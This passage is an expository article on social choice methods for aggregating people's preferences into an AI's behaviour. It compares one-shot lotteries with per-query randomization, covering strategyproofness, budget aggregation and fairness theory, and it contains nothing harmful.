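# One-Shot Lotteries and Per-Query Randomization in Choosing an AI's Values

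## What a randomized rule does and the two ways to use it

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgments. People compare pairs of responses, and training shifts the system towards the ones they prefer. These people often disagree. Some of them make mistakes, but careful people can also disagree about what a system should say about abortion or the treatment of animals, or how blunt it should be with someone in distress. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recent work, treats this as a problem for social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

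A participant is a person whose reported preferences count in deciding how the shared AI behaves. A contested query is a request on which participants' values call for different responses. The designer, which may be a company or a public body, collects the participants' reports and needs a rule that turns any set of reports into behaviour. A deterministic rule always turns the same reports into the same behaviour, while a randomized rule turns them into a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over values or responses. A designer who uses a randomized rule can either draw from the lottery once and keep the result permanently, or draw again on every query.

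### Why deterministic rules reward lying

The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), already uses a deterministic rule, though developers seldom describe it that way. They fit a score to people's pairwise comparisons and train the system to produce high-scoring responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that if comparisons are unlimited and each response's score can take any value, the scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method that gives each option points according to its place on each ballot.

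The Borda rule is easy to manipulate by misreporting preferences. Suppose three participants rank four responses, with three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. Two participants rank them a, b, c, d, and the third ranks them b, c, d, a. Response b wins with 7 points against 6 for a. But if one of the first two participants falsely reports a, c, d, b, moving her second choice to the bottom, b drops to 5 points, c rises to 5, and her first choice, a, wins with 6. Once participants expect each other to do this, the designer can no longer tell from the reports what anybody wants.

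### Gibbard's two theorems

Counting the votes differently does not solve the problem. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that it affects all significant voting systems in which chance plays no part, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same in 1975. In Bonifacio's (2023) statement of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if there are more than two options and participants may hold any preferences over them, a deterministic rule is unanimous and strategyproof if and only if it is dictatorial. A rule is unanimous if it selects an option whenever everyone puts that option first. It is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report. It is dictatorial if one fixed person always gets her first choice.

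The condition on the number of options is needed because with only two, majority voting is strategyproof, since a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. The unanimity condition excludes trivially strategyproof rules, such as one that always chooses option a, whatever the ballots.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, then examined rules that use voters' strict rankings (those with no ties) to assign each option a probability. A ranking alone does not determine which of two lotteries a voter prefers, so strategyproofness needs a fuller definition here. Under Gibbard's demanding definition, a false ranking must never give a voter a higher expected utility than her true ranking would, whatever utilities she attaches to the options, as long as they fit her true ranking.

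He described two simple strategyproof rules. In the first, officials put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and adopt its top option. In the second, they draw two options at random and use the ballots to decide between them by majority. He proved that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of rules, each of which either gives a single voter all the influence or confines the outcome to a fixed pair of options.

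Requiring unanimity rules out the components confined to two options. If everyone ranks z first, a component confined to x and y cannot select z, so with three or more options no such component can have any weight in the mixture. Each remaining component depends on one person's ballot alone. It must select her first choice when everyone else agrees with her, and because the other ballots have no effect on it, it must do so whatever they say. So a unanimous, strategyproof rule that accepts every strict ranking of three or more options must pick one participant at random, with fixed probabilities, and select that person's first choice. Gibbard, who credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein, stated it with a slightly stronger condition than unanimity, that an option gets no probability whenever everyone ranks some other option above it. There are other randomized rules, such as maximal lotteries,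 which choose a distribution that no other distribution beats in majority comparisons, but the corollary implies that participants can sometimes gain by lying under them.

How far the result binds the designer of an AI depends on its assumptions, two of which are doubtful. The first is that participants have strict preferences, since they will often be indifferent between some responses. The natural repair is to put participants in a random order, let the first narrow the options to her favourites, let the second choose among those, and so on. This rule is still strategyproof, but it can produce a lottery when a different one would be better for everyone. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) gives an example with four people and four options. The rule gives the options probabilities of 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12, but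 all four people would be better off with an even split between the first two. The paper also proves that, with at least four people and four options, no extension of random dictatorship that treats people alike and options alike can both avoid such waste and stay strategyproof.

The other doubtful assumption is that participants may hold any preferences at all. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume instead that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of a response, and that each query is a choice between two responses. More rules are then strategyproof, including a separate majority vote on every query. A designer whose contested queries each have only two candidate responses can therefore get honest reports without a lottery.

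### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship picks one participant according to preset probabilities and follows that person's values. The name is misleading in one respect, since nobody holds power before the draw. The probabilities can differ between participants, but Brandl and colleagues note that the rule treats all participants equally only when each of the n participants has a probability of 1/n.

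The case for telling the truth takes a few lines. Let λᵢ be the probability that the rule picks participant i, and let uᵢ be her utility. Her expected utility is

λᵢ · uᵢ(response chosen from her own report) + Σ λⱼ · uᵢ(response chosen from j's report), summed over all other participants j.

Her report affects only the first term, and an honest report makes that term as large as possible. A lie changes nothing if the rule picks somebody else, and can only hurt her if it picks her. This holds even if she doesn't know what others will report or, as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, what the probabilities are. But the designer must fix the probabilities before the reports arrive. If the designer gave extra weight to people who reported strong or unusual views, the λs would depend on the reports and participants would have a reason to exaggerate.

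Participants also have to understand why honest reporting is in their interest. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), a paper on the related problem of matching people to partners or places, cites laboratory experiments in which people sometimes misreported even though honesty was their best strategy. A designer who wants honest reports should therefore explain the rule as well as adopt it.

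To use random dictatorship, the designer also needs to know people's first choices, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooled pairwise comparisons do not reveal them. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Every pairwise comparison is tied. Every comparison is also tied if half rank them b, a, c and half rank them c, a, b. Yet b is nobody's first choice in the first population, while half the people in the second rank it first. Standard RLHF data, without a record of who made each comparison, cannot distinguish the two populations.

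### One draw for good, or a new draw for each query

Gibbard considered a community that must select exactly one option from a list, and he thought the strategyproof methods "grossly defective" for that purpose. A shared AI faces many contested queries, so its designer can repeat the draw, which Gibbard's voters could not do.

Under the single draw, also called a one-shot lottery, the designer runs a lottery once, before the AI answers its first query, to pick the participant whose values the AI will follow permanently. Whoever runs the draw learns the result at once. Even if the designer keeps it secret, others can learn which camp won, though not which of its members, from the AI's first response to a contested query.

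Under the per-query draw, the system runs a new, independent lottery for each query to choose the participant whose values decide that response only. The user sees the response but need not learn whose values produced it, and nobody, including the designer, knows the next result in advance. Everyone can, however, know the mixture in advance, which is the long-run proportions in which different values decide the AI's responses. An AI run this way has a stochastic policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses instead of specifying one fixed response. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider the per-query version the more natural of the two, and prove that in their model both versions have the same expected effect on every participant.

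The example used from here on is an AI with 100 participants. On contested queries, 60 of them want response a, 30 want response b and 10 want response c. Each letter stands for whatever that camp's values call for, so the content of response a changes from query to query while the camps stay the same. A majority vote would choose a every time. Even a slight majority can have this effect. Kim and colleagues show that with two responses and two camps of almost equal size, RLHF without regularization always gives the response the slightly larger camp wants, and that a tiny shift in numbers flips the outcome completely. Random dictatorship with equal weights picks each participant with probability 1/100, so the lottery over a, b and c is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

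Over the first ten contested queries, the two uses look like this:

| Use | Responses to queries 1 to 10 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw, someone from the a camp drawn | a a a a a a a a a a | 0.6 |
| Single draw, someone from the b camp drawn | b b b b b b b b b b | 0.3 |
| Single draw, someone from the c camp drawn | c c c c c c c c c c | 0.1 |
| Per-query draw, one possible run | a b a a a b a c a a | about 0.00025 |

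Over ten queries, the single draw allows only three histories, while the per-query draw allows 59,049, including the run in the table. Both uses give the same average counts: six responses for the a camp, three for the b camp and one for the c camp. The spread around those averages is very different. The c camp gets none of the ten responses with probability 0.9 under the single draw and about 0.35 (0.9 to the tenth power) under the per-query draw. All ten responses go to the a camp with probability 0.6 under the single draw and about 0.006 under the per-query draw. A per-query run usually will not match the proportions exactly over ten queries, since a split of exactly six, three and one has a probability of only about 11 percent.

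Economists use ex ante to mean before a draw and ex post to mean after it, so ex ante fairness concerns the chances people have and ex post fairness concerns what they get. In the example, a member of the c camp has a one in ten chance ex ante of getting the response she wants on any contested query under either use. Ex post, the single draw gives her camp every contested query or none, while a draw on every query gives it close to a hundred of the first thousand. A lottery is efficient ex post if it gives no chance to a response that everyone ranks below some other response, and efficient ex ante if there is no other lottery that everyone prefers to it. Random dictatorship always meets the ex post standard when rankings are strict. Gibbard proved in a further corollary that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule that always meets the ex ante standard must make one fixed person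 the dictator. Any random dictatorship that gives two or more people a real chance will therefore, for some sets of preferences, produce a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one.

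## Checking expected results and truthful reporting

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the single draw and the per-query draw are equivalent in expectation. Their proof allows participants to care more about some queries than others, but it requires their preferences to fit a particular model. Given this model, the proof is short, and it also shows which participants the result does not cover.

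### Measuring what an AI delivers

The model represents each response as a list of numbers, its features, such as how frank it is or how strongly it warns the user. Each query z comes with two candidate responses, and the feature difference α(z) is the first response's features minus the second's. Participant n has a list of weights θₙ, one for each feature, positive for features she likes and negative for those she dislikes. Multiplying each entry of α(z) by the matching weight and adding the products gives θₙ · α(z), the amount by which she prefers the first response, which is negative if she prefers the second.

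An AI gives the first response to query z with some probability p(z). The authors score it against an AI that tosses a fair coin on every query, so participant n's welfare is the average of (p(z) − ½) · (θₙ · α(z)) over the queries that users will send. Her weights are the same on every query, so they factor out of the average. What remains is the impact, ψ:

ψ = average over queries of (p(z) − ½) · α(z)

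welfare of participant n = θₙ · ψ

The impact is how much more of each feature the AI delivers than the coin-tossing AI would. Participants don't appear in the formula, but each one then values those quantities by her own weights.

The AI in the model has weights θ of its own, with p(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·α(z))). Its choices are close to coin tosses when the weights are small and become nearly deterministic as the weights grow. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the impacts such an AI can have fill a convex polytope (a shape with flat faces and no dents) that is symmetric about zero. Each point strictly inside the polytope comes from exactly one list of weights, apart from differences that affect no query. An AI that always gives one participant's preferred responses has an impact at a corner. Finite weights can't reach a corner, but large enough ones can get as close as the designer likes.

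### A case with two queries

Suppose that users send two queries equally often. In one, somebody asks for an opinion on the manuscript of a novel, and the AI can be frank or gentle. In the other, somebody asks about a herbal remedy, and the AI can include a warning or leave it out. The features are frankness and caution, and the feature differences are (4, 0) and (0, 4), a scale that keeps the arithmetic simple. An AI that is always frank and always warns has an impact of (1, 1), since each query makes up half the total and ½ · ½ · 4 = 1. Three participants have these preferences:

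| Participant | Weights | Preferred responses | Ideal impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (3, 1) | frank, warning | (1, 1) |
| Ben | (−1, 2) | gentle, warning | (−1, 1) |
| Carl | (−1, −1) | gentle, no warning | (−1, −1) |

Under a single draw with equal chances, the AI permanently has one of the three ideal impacts, which average (−1/3, 1/3). Under the per-query draw, the AI is frank with probability 1/3, which contributes ½ · (1/3 − ½) · 4 = −1/3, and it warns with probability 2/3, which contributes +1/3. The expected impact is again (−1/3, 1/3).

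Ana's expected welfare is therefore 3 · (−1/3) + 1 · (1/3) = −2/3 either way. Under the single draw, she gets 4 if the lottery picks her, −2 if it picks Ben and −4 if it picks Carl, which also averages −2/3. Ben expects 1 and Carl expects 0. Ana would be better off with coin tosses, because the other two disagree with her on the query she cares about most.

Lemma 1 generalises this. A participant's welfare is a weighted sum of the entries of the impact, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so her expected welfare depends only on the expected impact. Strategyproofness depends only on expected utilities, so if two procedures always produce the same expected impact from the same reports, either both are strategyproof or neither is. Proposition 2 applies this to random dictatorship with any number of participants and queries and any preset probabilities. Drawing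 a person once and drawing a person for each query have the same expected impact, and both are strategyproof and unanimous.

### Voting query by query

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove Proposition 2 by treating the per-query draw as a kind of vote. On each query, a participant's report counts as +1 if she prefers the first response and −1 if she prefers the second. A rule turns these votes into a score between −1 and 1, and the AI gives the first response with probability (1 + score)/2. They state in Theorem 2 that every such rule is strategyproof and unanimous if an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote makes it certain. The per-query draw is the rule whose score is the average vote weighted by the preset probabilities, and majority voting is another such rule.

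Honesty is the best strategy because a participant controls only her own votes. On any query, an honest vote either moves the probability in the direction she wants or leaves it unchanged, and a single honest report gives her an honest vote on every query. If Ben falsely claimed to like frankness, the chance of a frank response would rise from 1/3 to 2/3 and his expected welfare would fall from 1 to 1/3. Exaggerating has no effect because the rule uses only the direction of the weights, not their size.

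Ignoring how strongly the three participants feel lowers their average welfare. That average is highest, at 1, when the AI is frank and gives warnings. A majority vote on each query makes the AI gentle instead of frank, which lowers the average to 1/3, and the lottery averages 1/9.

The paper also gives a test for whether a rule is strategyproof. With everyone else's reports held fixed, it calls the results that a participant could bring about by changing her own report her menu. A rule is strategyproof if and only if, whatever the others report, each participant's honest report gets her the item she likes best on her menu. Nobody has yet found an explicit description of all the rules that pass this test, even for ordinary lotteries over a few options.

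### Replacing the lottery with one fixed model

By Theorem 3, the designer can replace the lottery with a single model. A random dictatorship's expected impact is a point in the polytope, and if that point lies strictly inside, exactly one list of model weights produces it. A model trained with those weights gives every participant the same expected welfare as the lottery.

For Ana, Ben and Carl, the model has to be frank with probability 1/3 and warn with probability 2/3. Solving 1/(1 + e^(−4θ)) = 1/3 gives a weight of about −0.17 on frankness, and solving the same equation with 2/3 gives about +0.17 on caution. None of the three people holds these values, and the model mixes its responses because its weights are small.

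If Carl also wanted warnings, the AI would have to warn every time, which would put the target on the boundary. A weight of 1.25 on caution produces a warning on 99.3 percent of such queries, but no weight produces one on all of them. For a target on the boundary, the theorem shows only that it can be approached as a limit.

The fixed model matches the lottery's total impact, but it need not match the mixture on each query. Suppose there is only one feature, 80 percent of participants like it, and two equally common queries have feature differences of 1 and 2. The per-query draw gives the first response 80 percent of the time on both queries. The fixed model gives it about 70 percent of the time on the query with a difference of 1 and about 85 percent on the other. Measured by total impact, no participant is better or worse off, because the excess on the query with more at stake makes up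 for the shortfall on the other. But a participant who had been promised her camp's share of each kind of query would not get it.

### How much welfare the lottery gives up

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss from random dictatorship on four existing sets of human choices. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given five facts about each, such as years spent waiting. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity, 412 Food Rescue, each made 45 choices about who should receive a donation. In the third, people chose between two groups of characters in trolley problems from the Moral Machine project. The fourth, Community Alignment, contains more than 200,000 comparisons of chatbot responses by over 3,000 annotators in five countries. The researchers kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons and described the responses using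 15 features.

They fitted weights to each person's own choices, then compared several AIs. One maximised average welfare, one used standard RLHF, and one was a random dictatorship with equal chances, compiled into a single model. Others maximised average welfare subject to a minimum for each person. The table shows how far the random dictatorship fell short of the maximum. The average majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, averaged over queries, so it is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if every query splits people evenly.

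| Data | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people are more divided. By Lemma 1, the figures apply equally to the single draw and the per-query draw, so they can help decide whether to use a lottery but not which kind. But welfare also varied less between people under the random dictatorship than under standard RLHF or the welfare-maximising AI, at least when people's choices were modelled as close to deterministic. Some Community Alignment annotators still did worse under all three methods than they would have with coin tosses.

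The percentages are less precise than they look. Adding up welfare requires comparing one person's utility with another's. A person who chooses consistently gets larger fitted weights than one who wavers, so consistency counts as strength of feeling in the totals. The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. Its fitted weights predicted only 60.1 percent of held-out choices, and their log loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from guessing 50–50 every time. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore be fitting error. The strategyproofness results do not depend on comparing people's utilities, but the experiments did not test them, because the data record choices that people had already made for other purposes.

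In principle the loss has no limit. Suppose nine of ten participants prefer response b to response a by 1 unit each, and the tenth prefers response a by 20 units. Always giving response a would put the group's total 5.5 units above what coin tosses achieve. A random dictatorship with equal chances gives response a only 10% of the time, which puts the total 4.4 units below coin tosses. Proposition 3 shows that for any preset probabilities and any positive fraction, however small, there are preferences under which the lottery achieves less than that fraction of the maximum. The result requires at least two independent features and a welfare total that counts more than one person.

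The loss was much smaller than this in all four data sets. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good but differed over how much those features mattered. Abandoning the lottery would not solve the problem either. A majority vote among the same ten participants always gives b, and its total is 5.5 units below that of coin tosses and lower than the lottery's.

### What the equivalence assumes

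The two uses are interchangeable in expectation only if the model correctly describes how participants judge an AI. One requirement is that welfare adds up across queries, which fails when what a participant gains from one response depends on the others. The guarantee also covers only what the features describe. If they leave out something people care about, as the authors acknowledge, the guarantee holds only for the approximation.

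Welfare must also be linear in frequencies. A participant must gain exactly as much when response b goes from 0 to 10 percent of queries as when it goes from 80 to 90 percent, and she must be indifferent between a guaranteed 10 percent and a one in ten chance of 100 percent. The authors tested a different kind of linearity by including squared features in their model of people's utilities, which lets the value of an extra year of life, for example, shrink as years accumulate. Including squared features predicted choices better on both of their measures only in the kidney data, and leaving them out reduced welfare by at most 4 percent in any data set. Each choice in the data was between two single options, so the data don't show how people value a response that an AI gives thousands of times.

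Finally, the authors assume that the designer knows or can estimate how often each query will come up. A designer who actually draws a person for each query doesn't need this assumption, since the draw works the same way whatever users ask. The compiled model does need it, because its weights balance an excess on one query against a shortfall on another, and the balance fails if users start sending the two in different proportions.

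### When a participant cares about the mixture

Of these requirements, linearity in frequencies matters most for incentives. Consider a participant who thinks an AI consulted by millions of people should mostly give response a to some contested question, but who doesn't want b to disappear. There are ten participants. The other nine report a, and the tenth has the utility

1.2 · √(share of a) + √(share of b).

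If the AI always gives a, she gets 1.20, and if it always gives b, she gets 1.00, so her honest first choice is a. Because of the square roots, the first few b responses are worth more to her than the a responses they replace, so her ideal is a mix of about 59 percent a and 41 percent b, which would give her 1.56.

Under the per-query draw, if she truthfully names *a*, all ten participants have named it, so the AI always gives *a* and she gets 1.20. If she falsely names *b*, the AI gives *a* 90 percent of the time and *b* 10 percent of the time in the long run, and she gets 1.2 · √0.9 + √0.1, or about 1.45. Under the single draw, the AI never mixes the two, so telling the truth gets her 1.20 for certain, while lying gets her a 90 percent chance of 1.20 and a 10 percent chance of 1.00. Lying is then worth 0.9 · 1.20 + 0.1 · 1.00 = 1.18, so she does better to tell the truth.

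Lying benefits her even when there are few queries. If the AI will face the question only twice, with a new draw each time, naming b already gives her an expected utility of 1.26. If all ten participants had her utility function, we could no longer infer their preferences from their reports. They would all want the same thing, yet in the stable outcome six would name a and four would name b, and nothing would determine which four.

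Asking people for a whole mixture instead of a single response doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. The AI picks a participant for each query and draws a response from her reported mixture, so the long-run shares are the average of all the reports. If the tenth participant honestly reports 59 percent a and 41 percent b, her report counts for only a tenth of that average, and b ends up with about 4 percent of queries. She can get closer to the mixture she wants by claiming to want only b.

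| Her report | Per-query draw | Single draw |
|---|---|---|
| Response a only | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Response b only | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| Her ideal mixture | 1.38 | 1.24 |

Under the single draw, her best strategy is to report her ideal mixture honestly, because her report matters only if the lottery picks her, and then she gets what she reported. The single draw is therefore strategyproof however people feel about mixtures. Despite this advantage, she expects less from the single draw (1.24) than from the per-query draw (1.38), even if she is honest under both.

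### Truthful rules for choosing a mixture

Economists and computer scientists know this difficulty as budget aggregation, the problem of combining many people's proposals for dividing a sum of money. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) point out in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* that averaging the proposals is easy to manipulate. A voter who wants a 60–40 split between two projects may ask for 100–0 to pull the average towards 60. They note that their results also apply to other divisible resources, such as time. An AI's responses to a recurring query can be divided in the same way.

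Some researchers look for rules that are both truthful and proportional. A rule is proportional if, whenever each voter wants their favorite option to receive everything, each option receives a share equal to the fraction of voters who favor it. Random dictatorship is proportional when it draws a voter on every query, with equal chances for each voter.

For two options, exactly one rule is truthful and proportional, treats voters alike, and responds continuously to their reports. It adds n + 1 fixed reports, called phantoms, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, to the reports of the n voters and takes the median. For the ten participants, the phantoms are 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Nine participants report 1 as their ideal share for a, and the tenth honestly reports 0.59. The median of these 21 numbers is 0.9, so the AI gives a on 90 percent of queries, and the tenth participant gets 1.45 by telling the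 truth.

The menu test shows why this works. With the other nine reports fixed, she can produce any share of a between 0.9 and 1 under either the average or the median with phantoms. Her favourite on that menu is 0.9, the point nearest her ideal. If she is honest, the average gives her about 0.96 and the phantom rule gives her 0.9. With two options, the phantom rule is truthful for anyone whose preferences are single-peaked, meaning that they like a mixture less the further it moves from their ideal in either direction. The square-root utility meets that condition.

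A designer with two candidate responses can therefore use the phantom rule to set the probabilities, keeping the per-query draw and still getting honest reports from people who care about the mixture. The drawback is that the resulting mixture differs from the average of what people honestly want, here 0.90 instead of 0.96. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) uses that distance to measure how unfair a truthful rule can be.

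With three or more responses, the separate medians for each response generally do not add up to 1. Freeman and colleagues solve this by moving the phantoms, which all start at 0 and rise together until the medians sum to 1. In the version they call independent markets, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise, with none going above 1. Suppose three voters want the divisions (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). When the phantoms reach 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the medians are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the procedure stops. The plain average is about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.20.

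The independent markets mechanism is truthful and proportional for any number of options, but the proof requires a stronger assumption about preferences. Each voter must judge a division by adding up its distance from her ideal across the options, so that a shortfall in one option counts as much as an equal excess in another. The participant with the square-root utility does not judge divisions this way, so the guarantee would not cover her if the AI had three candidate responses.

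The rule can also settle on a division when another would be better for some voters and worse for none. Freeman and colleagues show that only one rule in the moving-phantom family never does this, the one that minimises the total distance from people's proposals. That rule is not proportional. If 100 voters want everything spent on one project and 99 want everything spent on another, it gives the first project the whole budget. According to *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024), no rule inside or outside the family can in general be efficient, strategyproof and proportional at once, although this is possible when there are only two voters or two options. de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found truthful rules outside the family in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*. They also proved that the known limits on the family's fairness apply to every truthful rule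 that is continuous and treats voters alike and options alike.

### Linking many decisions

These rules handle people who care about proportions, but they don't recover what the lottery loses by ignoring how strongly people feel. Ana, for example, cared three times as much about frankness as about warnings. When there is a single decision, asking people how strongly they feel only encourages them to exaggerate. But an AI faces many decisions, so the designer can limit how often each person claims to feel strongly.

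*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) begins with two people choosing between two options. Each person prefers one of the options by either 1 or 2 units, and the four possible preferences are equally likely. Ideally, the person who cares more would win every disagreement. With only one decision, the best rule under which both people would report honestly is a vote, with a coin toss if they disagree. For two people, this is the same as random dictatorship with equal chances.

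Suppose they face a large number K of such decisions, and each person must report a strong preference for the first option on exactly a quarter of them, a weak preference for it on another quarter, and likewise for the second option. The organiser then settles each decision as if the reports were true. A person who claims to care strongly about a minor decision has one fewer strong claim to use on a decision that matters to her, so she gains nothing by swapping them. Compared with coin tosses alone, the vote raises the pair's total by an average of 0.75 units per decision and the ideal rule raises it by 0.875, so linking the decisions can increase their gain by up to a sixth.

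Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a general version for any number of people. As K grows, there is an equilibrium in which everyone is as truthful as the rationing permits, and in every equilibrium people's utilities approach the target. Some lies remain because a person's real preferences will rarely match her quotas exactly, but the share of decisions affected shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so going from 100 decisions to 10,000 cuts it about tenfold. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”*, later found that the original definition of approximate truthfulness was too strict. The theorem holds with a looser bound, under which the share of lies still approaches zero.

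The guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness because honesty is best only in equilibrium, and only under conditions that a shared AI may not meet. The organiser has to know how often each participant holds each preference in order to set the quotas. Preferences also have to be independent from one decision to the next, but a person's views on one contested query often predict her views on another. If decisions come one after another instead of all at once, the result holds only for people patient enough to save their strong claims for later queries.

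To gain from linking decisions, a designer would also have to replace random dictatorship with a rule that weighs how strongly people feel. The theorem requires a target rule that no other rule could improve on for everyone, judged before people know their preferences on each decision. Random dictatorship fails that standard in the two-person example, because each person would give up influence over the decisions she cares little about in return for more influence over the rest.

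## Comparing fairness before and after the draw

In the example with 100 participants, the c camp expects 10 percent of contested queries to go its way under either method, but its actual share varies far more under the single draw. The standard deviation of that share is √(0.1 · 0.9) = 0.30 under the single draw. Under the per-query draw, it is 0.30/√N after N contested queries, or 0.003 after 10,000.

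A member who cares about what the AI tells everybody will look at her camp's share, while one who cares only about the responses she receives will look at her own queries, which are far fewer. If she sends 20 contested queries, her chance of getting nothing she wants is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, under the per-query draw, compared with 90 percent under the single draw. Under the single draw, all ten members win or lose together. If each of them sends 20 queries under the per-query draw, on average about one of the ten gets nothing, but the chance that all ten get nothing is below one in a billion.

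### Whether equal chances matter in themselves

The best-known argument that they don't comes from John Harsanyi's 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society all rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. He argued that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The disputed step is the independence axiom, one of the conditions behind expected utility, which implies that if society ranks two outcomes equally, it must rank any lottery between them equal to both.

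Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used an example to object to applying the independence axiom to social choices. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin. If society is indifferent between A having the good and B having it, the axiom implies that the coin toss is no better than giving the good to A. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a fair chance.

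Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, worked out what social welfare looks like if Diamond is right. They dropped the independence axiom and required instead that society strictly prefer an even lottery between two equally ranked options whenever some people favour one option and some the other. A further condition says that a lottery with chances of 1/3 and 2/3 between two such options is as good as one with chances of 2/3 and 1/3. Together with standard assumptions, these conditions make social welfare a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple case for two people is

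W = k(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, with k at least 0 and less than 1.

With k = ½, giving the good to A scores 0.5 and tossing a coin scores 0.75. As k approaches 1, the difference disappears and the function ranks options as Harsanyi's unweighted sum does.

A designer with a contested query is in the same position as Diamond's government, so Diamond's argument is a reason to prefer a lottery to always following one camp. It gives no reason to prefer a one-shot lottery to per-query randomization, or the reverse, because W depends only on expected utilities, and these are the same under both as long as a participant's welfare rises linearly with her share of responses.

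Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries do nothing for fairness, and that even if they did, nobody would need to add one, because accidents of birth and personal history already distribute advantages at random. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". By this reasoning, a member of the c camp has already had her draw, since a different upbringing could have put her in the a camp. Epstein and Segal answer that an extra lottery helps only if society is still indifferent between the options when it chooses. If people had equal prospects before birth, nature's draw may have removed the reason for another one, which would explain why few people want to reassign genes at random. But their theory doesn't specify the moment from which to judge people's chances. A majority vote might be fair to everybody if we judge from before birth,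 but it gives the c camp no chance if we judge from when the designer collects the reports. The later starting point seems more natural for a designer, whose participants arrive with their values already formed.

Drawing lots also gives a designer less opportunity to favour her own camp, and this argument for lotteries doesn't depend on any of the above. Judge Baldwin made a similar argument at the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. Baldwin said that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because there was no other way to guard against "partiality and oppression".

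### Dividing responses instead of chances

The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness distinguishes between the two uses. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, summarises the theory as requiring that people's claims to a good be satisfied in proportion to their strength. If several people have claims to one indivisible good, Broome recommends a lottery that gives each person, as a surrogate for the good, a chance that matches the strength of her claim. If the good is divisible, people should get shares of the good itself.

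The AI's behaviour over 10,000 queries is easy to divide, even though a single response is not. The single draw therefore gives most participants only a surrogate when the designer could have given them real shares. The per-query draw also relies on surrogates for each query, but over many queries its results come close to the proportions. This is the strongest philosophical argument for the per-query draw, but it depends on treating the queries as one large good. If each response instead raises a separate question of fairness, the per-query draw is 10,000 lotteries for indivisible goods, each as fair as the single draw.

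Fairness also depends on what people have claims to. Random dictatorship with equal chances gives the 100 participants equal influence but not equal satisfaction, because a member of the a camp gets her way six times as often as a member of the c camp. A designer who wanted equal satisfaction would draw a camp instead of a person and give each camp a one-third chance. But people could then gain by creating new camps. Suppose everyone names a or c, so that each gets half the responses, and one member of the a camp has utilities of 1 for a, 0.9 for b and 0 for c. If she names b instead, she creates a third camp and raises her expected utility from 0.5 to about 0.63.

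Equal satisfaction isn't enough to make an outcome good, either. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims get perfect fairness if they all receive the same amount, "however large or small the amount may be". An AI that refused every contested query would meet that standard.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, and later Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, studied proportional influence formally as "fair mixing". In their model, each participant either likes or dislikes each outcome. Individual fair share requires that each of the n participants have at least a 1/n chance of liking the chosen outcome. Unanimous fair share requires that people with identical preferences have a chance of liking it at least equal to their fraction of the population. Group fair share applies to any group, including one whose members disagree, and requires that the chance of at least one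 member liking the outcome be at least the group's fraction of the population.

Random dictatorship with equal chances meets all three standards. It picks a member of any given group with probability equal to the group's fraction, then chooses something that member likes. If the group's members agree, they all like it. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) classes these guarantees as ex ante, so the single draw satisfies them as fully as the per-query draw does. If we read the probabilities as shares of actual responses, the single draw violates the guarantees as soon as the designer announces the result, while the per-query draw approximately satisfies them over many queries.

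### When to measure the worst-off camp's share

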